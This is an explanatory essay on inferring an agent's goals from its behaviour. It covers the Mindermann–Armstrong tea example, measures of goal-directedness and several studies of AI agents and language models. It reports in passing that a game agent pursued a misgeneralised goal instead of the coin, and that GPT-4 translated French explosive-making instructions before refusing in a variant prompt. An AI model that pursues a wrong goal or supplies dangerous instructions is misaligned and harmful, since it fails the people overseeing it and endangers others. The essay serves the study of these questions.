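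The shortest description of the routine might be "do whatever a rational person who wanted tea would do", rather than a long list of movements. Someone who claims that she wants nothing can therefore use the same calculation as someone who thinks she wants tea. The explanation that she is perfectly irrational is also about as short as the explanation that she is rational, because a programmer can turn one into the other by adding two minus signs.

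These results hold only for a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which a single symbol stood for the rational explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong go further and argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would accept is considerably longer than the routine, because it has to specify exactly when the friend's choices are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of a person would have to include the size of every such bias. If they are right, an observer who preferred simpler explanations would choose a wrong one. Even if they aren't, the observer couldn't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

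All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so a host who only wants to know what his friend will do next can ignore the difference. It matters if he wants to help her, because a perfectly irrational friend would want tea least of all. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to this problem. If every reward function is possible, then whatever a helper does, the loss under at least one of them is at least half the worst possible loss. The explanations would also make different predictions if something changed how the friend chose. For example, a friend who had hated tea all along would stop making it if she became rational.

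### What people assume about one another

People judge what others want all the time, and their judgements often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn by observing behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

Dennett's assumption that people have certain basic desires and the efficiency principle together rule out explaining a friend's behaviour as going to great trouble to get a drink she hates. They don't have to be exact, and they allow for mistakes such as looking in the wrong cupboard.

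The host can't confirm these assumptions by watching her, but he may have other grounds for them. He knows that he goes to the kettle because he wants tea, and his friend is built much like him. He would have less reason to rely on this comparison if he were watching a machine.

### When a goal is a useful description

An observer who allows every kind of utility function can fit one to any behaviour. Consider a cat that always walks from the kitchen to the hall, from the hall to the bedroom, and from the bedroom back to the kitchen. No ranking of the rooms explains this, because the cat would have to prefer each room to the one before it, which makes its preferences circular. But the observer can rank whole histories instead of rooms. If he gives a value of 1 to every history in which the cat keeps to its circuit and 0 to every other, the cat maximises utility. This is uninformative, because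 he could do the same for any other behaviour.

One proposal is to measure how purposive a system is by how much shorter the description of its behaviour becomes when it refers to a goal. For example, a toy robot is on a floor of 10 by 10 tiles, with a ball on another tile. The robot and ball can be arranged in 9,900 ways, and in each the robot rolls in one of four directions. Each direction takes two bits to record, so listing them all takes 19,800 bits.

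Now suppose the robot always takes a shortest route to the ball, and that stating this goal takes 300 bits. In 1,800 combinations, the ball is in the same row or column, and only one direction is best. In the other 8,100, two directions are equally good, so the description needs one more bit to specify which the robot takes. The total is 8,400 bits, a saving of 11,400. Stating that the robot has no goal takes even fewer bits, but it leaves all four directions open every time, so the full description still takes about 19,800 bits and saves nothing.

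How much a goal shortens the description of a system's behaviour depends on what counts as a description. A programmer could replace the long list of actions with a short program that finds a route to the ball and takes the next step. Describing the system by its goal would then save only the length of the route-finding instructions. However capable the system was, the saving could never be much greater than the length of the shortest planning program. To avoid this limit, the measure would also have to count the time it takes to derive a prediction from a description. An observer of Dennett's chess computer in the Game of Life saves time by looking for a good move, whichever description is shorter.

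### Predicting a system in a new setting

An observer who knows a system's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting, because he doesn't know what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much the observer can still predict. It assumes that the system has an internal model of the world and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer can't see the model, but he knows the results of every decision in the setting where he has watched the system, and he assumes that the system's beliefs about those results are correct.

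In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Doctors want to use the system for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the past, 40 of every 100 patients had this blood pressure without the drug.

| Out of 100 patients taking the new drug | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Would have had this blood pressure anyway, and do well | 40 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
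| Have this blood pressure only because of the drug, and do well | 0 to 60 | 0 to 60 |
| Total who do well | 40 to 100 | 20 to 80 |

Nobody has seen what happens to the other 60 patients at this blood pressure, so the system could believe almost anything about them. If it believes A would help 80 patients and B only 20, it will choose A. If it believes A would help 40 and B 80, it will choose B. Both beliefs match everything the observer has seen, even though A looked better for patients who already had this blood pressure.

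He could make a firm prediction if the drug changed less. Suppose 90 of the 100 patients would have had this blood pressure anyway, and all 90 do well on A but only 45 on B. Then A helps at least 90 patients and B at most 55, so he can be sure the system will choose A without knowing more about its model. But if he knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, he can't rule out either treatment, no matter how long he has watched.

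The prediction also gets weaker if the system has its own idea of health. In the original example, A could help anywhere from 40 fewer patients than B to 80 more. Suppose the system agrees with the doctors' test in at least 90% of the cases where the test shows that a patient is healthy. By the system's own standard, A could then help anywhere from 64 fewer patients than B to 82 more. If its idea of health might have nothing to do with the test, the observer can't predict its choice at all.

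Bellot and colleagues prove these limits for a system that maximises utility, and an observer of a real system may be able to predict less. The observer can also narrow the range by watching the system in more settings or learning how blood pressure affects the disease. Even then, the observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that the system thinks its decisions are unfair, because the same behaviour fits the belief that they are fair. Unfair here means that a patient would have done better or worse as a member of another group.

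### Guarantee the outcome and see what changes

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a way to find out what an agent intends without knowing its utility function. The observer guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent still acts as before. For example, Alice would stop watering her plants if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were certain to get the money anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but did not intend to destroy the car.

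The host can test whether his friend is getting up for tea by bringing her a cup. If she sits down again, she probably wanted tea. If she keeps going, she may have wanted something else or had several reasons for getting up. Ward and colleagues allow for several reasons by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that would together change what the agent does.

In 2022, Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues studied an artificial agent trained on a video game in which a character collects a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the training levels. When the researchers put it directly in front of the agent, the agent still headed for the end of the level, so getting the coin was not enough of a reason, by itself, for it to run to the right. An agent that had trained with coins in many places did change its behaviour when the coin was moved. In the original levels, both agents would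 have appeared to want the coin.

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Instructed to make a user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. In a less successful test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. But the added sentence may have done more than guarantee that he already knew. It named the explosive, which may have been what let GPT-4 recognise the subject of the text, or it may have made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm.

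The test doesn't solve Mindermann and Armstrong's problem. A perfectly irrational friend who hates tea would also sit down when her host brought her a cup, and so would a friend who was just following a routine. Ward and colleagues prove that their test reveals an agent's intentions only if the agent is assumed to respond to every change in the way that is best for its own utility. If the host assumes that his friend is roughly rational, the test can help him work out which of several things she wants.

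### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure of goal-directedness. Under this measure, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming it is pursuing that goal as well as possible. A mouse that always takes the best route to some cheese scores high for the goal of reaching it, and a mouse that wanders at random scores low.

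*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that a score for how goal-directed a mouse is can't be an objective property of the mouse, because it depends on how the observer defines the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat the cheese now or only claim it for later. The score also depends on how the observer models the situation. When two mice compete, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

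Looking inside the system may not help, because different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then tried to train another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They tested only one way of reading the numbers, on small artificial tasks, so the result is weak evidence that nobody could find a goal inside a system.

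Rajcic and Søgaard still accept that goal-directedness scores can be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear, and they recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations.

A stronger argument for measuring is that a score can depend on the observer's question without depending on his opinion. Once he has specified the goal and the maze, the mouse either takes the best route or doesn't. He can also test some finer distinctions. If he swaps the cheddar for brie and the mouse still comes, "it wants cheese" predicts its behaviour better than "it wants cheddar". But he can always think of another distinction he hasn't tested, and some of these may not correspond to anything in the mouse. Someone setting a mousetrap doesn't need to settle them all. He doesn't need to know, for example, whether the mouse would wait until tomorrow for a larger piece.

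### Testing language models

A system may score low because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it is pursuing it badly. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues try to separate these causes by first measuring a model's abilities, then measuring whether it uses them. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has.

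Suppose a model can weigh a batch of parcels correctly 95% of the time and can pick the heaviest from a list of weights equally reliably. If it uses both abilities when asked to find the heaviest parcel, it should succeed about 90% of the time. If it succeeds only 60% of the time, perhaps because it guesses instead of weighing, the researcher counts the difference as a lack of goal-directedness.

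Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. However, combining two abilities may require a further ability that the separate tests don't measure, so a willing model could still fall short. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent's behaviour and probes its internal activity. The agent's performance changed with task difficulty, and irrelevant cues that resembled a goal affected its behaviour. It performed well when the researchers altered the environment without making the task harder, and when it had to reach one goal on the way to another. Someone who saw only its response to the irrelevant cues might have underestimated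 how steadily it could pursue a goal.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied errors instead. They asked whether models fail in the same way each time, as a system that steadily pursued a wrong goal might, or inconsistently. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times in most tests, and divided its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the researchers' term for the share of the error due to variance. The table shows the calculation for a question with four options, where A is correct. It uses squared error, one of several versions of the measure the researchers tried.

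| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| All four equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A nine times out of ten, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

A model that is nearly always right can still have the highest incoherence, because incoherence depends on what kind of errors the model makes, not how many.

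Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but more incoherent.

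Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. Letting a model reason for longer before answering slightly reduced incoherence in most cases, and averaging several answers reduced it more.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, their failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results support this for tasks with clear right answers, but errors do not reliably reveal goals. A model that always gives the same wrong answer may have a false belief rather than a wrong goal. A student determined to fail a test might choose the wrong answers B, C and D equally often, and a third of her error would count as incoherence even though her aim never changed.

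The researchers also believe their tasks gave the models reasonably well-specified objectives. They warn that consistent errors could dominate if engineers trained a capable system on a badly specified objective. All the models they name date from 2025, so the results don't show how newer systems fail.

### A system unlike a human

Suppose a warehouse manager spends a month watching a robot of an unfamiliar make carry boxes to a door. She can predict that it will carry the next box there, as long as conditions stay much the same. This prediction doesn't depend on whether the robot wants the boxes at the door, follows a routine or has no goal at all.

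She can learn more by changing one thing at a time. If she puts a box at the door herself and the robot moves on to the next one, it is responding to where the boxes are rather than just repeating a trip. If she moves the door and the robot finds it, she can predict that it will cope with some other changes to the building. If it leaves a heavy box behind, she should check whether it can lift that much before she concludes that moving heavy boxes isn't part of its goal. After enough of these tests, "it takes boxes to the door" may describe the robot very well for the purpose of running the warehouse.

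Describing a robot as trying to deliver boxes doesn't tell an observer what it will do if a child is standing in the doorway. She could be nearly certain that a human porter would stop, even if she had never seen it happen, because she knows what people generally care about besides delivering boxes. She can't assume that the robot would stop, however reliably it has delivered boxes, so she has to test it safely or find out how its makers built it.
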